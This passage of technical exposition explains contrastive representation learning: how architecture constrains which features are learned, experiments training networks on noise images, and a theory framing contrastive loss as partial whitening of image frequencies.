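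The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to produce any similarity. Convolutional networks are not, and here their limits make the representation useful. For the example with 1s and −1s, Saunshi and colleagues proved a guarantee that does account for the architecture. When the label is one of the preserved numbers, a linear network's error is at most a constant times the gap between its loss and the lowest loss any linear network can reach.

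HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extended this approach to networks with limited capacity. Such networks recover the groupings in the data that suit their architecture and ignore many others. Zaliaduonis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about latent factors. When augmentation leaves some factors fixed, unlimited data do not make up for a missing constraint.

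### Learning from images of noise

A network can learn something useful about photographs without being trained on them. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks with MoCo-v2 on images from simple random processes, then fitted linear probes on ImageNet.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |
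| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| Mixture of four kinds of artificial image | 40.1% |
| Output of an image generator with random weights | 38.1% |
| Noise with some statistics of photographs | 35.3% |
| Overlapping random shapes | 20.0% |
| None (untrained network) | 4.4% |

The artificial images contain no dogs or teapots, but training on them raised accuracy from 4.4% to as much as 40.1%. Baradad and colleagues found that the images had to vary a lot and share some structure with photographs. The mixture contained four times as many images as each single source, which may have helped.

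The formula for the best similarity cannot explain this, because it covers only views that occur in training, and none of those views are photographs. The network's output for a photograph depends on how it generalizes from noise, which the premises don't determine.

### Contrastive learning as partial whitening

In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) start from this result and question whether invariance is enough to make features useful. People can write down features that are invariant to SimCLR's simple augmentations. For example, converting an image to greyscale and evening out its local contrast removes the effect of colour distortion, and other known techniques handle certain random crops. Torralba and Weiss argue that such features are not much use for recognising objects. They do not measure this directly, but they prove that in a simple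 setting, perfect invariance and the lowest loss are not enough to single out useful features.

They first rewrite the contrastive loss. With infinitely many negatives, the uniformity term is, up to a constant, minus the cross-entropy between the distribution of the embeddings and a blurred copy of it. If the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, this has an exact formula, and the loss becomes

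t E‖y(x̃) − y(x)‖² − ½ Σᵢ [ log(σᵢ² + ε) + σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + ε) ]

where y(x) is the embedding of an image, x̃ is its augmented copy, t is the inverse of the temperature, ε is 1/(2t), and σᵢ² is the variance of the embeddings along their i-th principal direction. The variances must add up to 1. A ResNet-18 reached almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this loss as with InfoNCE.

The second part of the loss is lower when the variances are equal. With two directions and t = 1, it is −0.50 for variances of 0.5 and 0.5, and −0.32 for variances of 0.9 and 0.1. Statisticians call data with equal variance in all directions white.

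Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes, and the power at a frequency is the squared strength of the pattern at that frequency. Photographs have much more power at low frequencies than at high ones. Torralba and Weiss assume that an image's statistics are the same at every position. Under this assumption, the strengths at different frequencies in a large image are nearly independent and Gaussian, whether the image is a photograph or noise.

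Their first theorem about images covers crops that wrap around the edges, changes of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes all frequencies above a cutoff. One best representation measures the power at K frequencies below the cutoff, leaving out overall brightness, then divides each by its average over the dataset and scales the result to length 1. Shifting an image doesn't change the power at any frequency, and the scaling cancels contrast, so both views always get the same embedding. Dividing by the average power makes all the outputs vary equally. Both parts of the loss are therefore as low as they can be.

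The theorem holds for any K frequencies below the cutoff. A network that measures only broad patterns therefore has the same loss as one that measures only fine stripes, though they may differ greatly in how well they recognise objects. The augmentations make the network discard position and contrast, but they don't determine which of the remaining information it keeps. They therefore only partly determine which factors the similarity responds to.

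Harder augmentations leave less undetermined. The second theorem covers crops with added noise and any blur, for a network with one layer of filters followed by squaring, averaging over the image and a linear layer. This network can reach its lowest loss with sinusoidal filters, and a procedure called waterfilling determines which frequencies it measures and how strongly.

Waterfilling hands out the total variance of 1 in small portions. Each frequency has a cost λ, the average squared change in its measured power between views, divided by the variance of that power across images. The next portion goes to the frequency with the lowest value of

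λ − r − r², where r = ε / (P + ε)

and P is the variance that the frequency has already received. As P grows, r shrinks and further portions become less worthwhile. Suppose t = 1 and three frequencies have costs of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.5. The first ends up with about 0.6 of the variance, the second with 0.4 and the third with nothing.

If both views contain noise, λ is larger for weaker frequencies. It is about 0.16 for a frequency with 100 times the power of the noise and 1.7 for one with 10 times. The network therefore drops fine patterns, where photographs have little power. Among the frequencies it keeps, it weakens the strongest ones to equalise their variance, so it is most sensitive to patterns of medium size. Torralba and Weiss call this partial whitening, because only some frequencies are equalised.

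To test the theory, they trained such one-layer networks on six kinds of artificial image and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, mostly in greyscale. When the two views were shifted crops of equal size, the filters became waves on every dataset, and the networks' sensitivity to each frequency roughly followed the prediction. With blur, contrast inversion and horizontal flips, the filters also became waves or sums of a few waves.

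Partial whitening accounts for most of what these networks gained. A fixed linear formula that whitens the 32 strongest components of the CIFAR-10 images, with no contrastive training and little invariance, gave 47% accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier. With most augmentations, the trained networks did about as well. Networks trained on artificial images recognised CIFAR-10 objects better when those images had a power spectrum closer to CIFAR-10's. This could explain learning from noise, because a network can learn which frequencies to measure from images that contain no objects. But these networks are far simpler than the ResNet-50s that Baradad and colleagues trained, and the explanation may cover only part of the ResNet-50s' gains.

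The exception matters most for SimCLR. With a standard set of strong augmentations, including crops of random size and nonlinear colour changes, the filters responded to small regions instead of forming waves, and accuracy was higher than with whitening. The theory therefore fits simple augmentations best, and invariance may still contribute much to the methods that people use.

Even in the simple networks, longer training with shifted crops on CIFAR-10 moved the filters towards finer patterns. The loss kept falling, but accuracy peaked after about 100 passes through the data and then declined. Xue and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a ResNet-18 with a supervised contrastive loss on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100. Its ability to tell the 100 finer classes apart improved for about 200 passes and then fell, while its accuracy on the broad categories never dropped.
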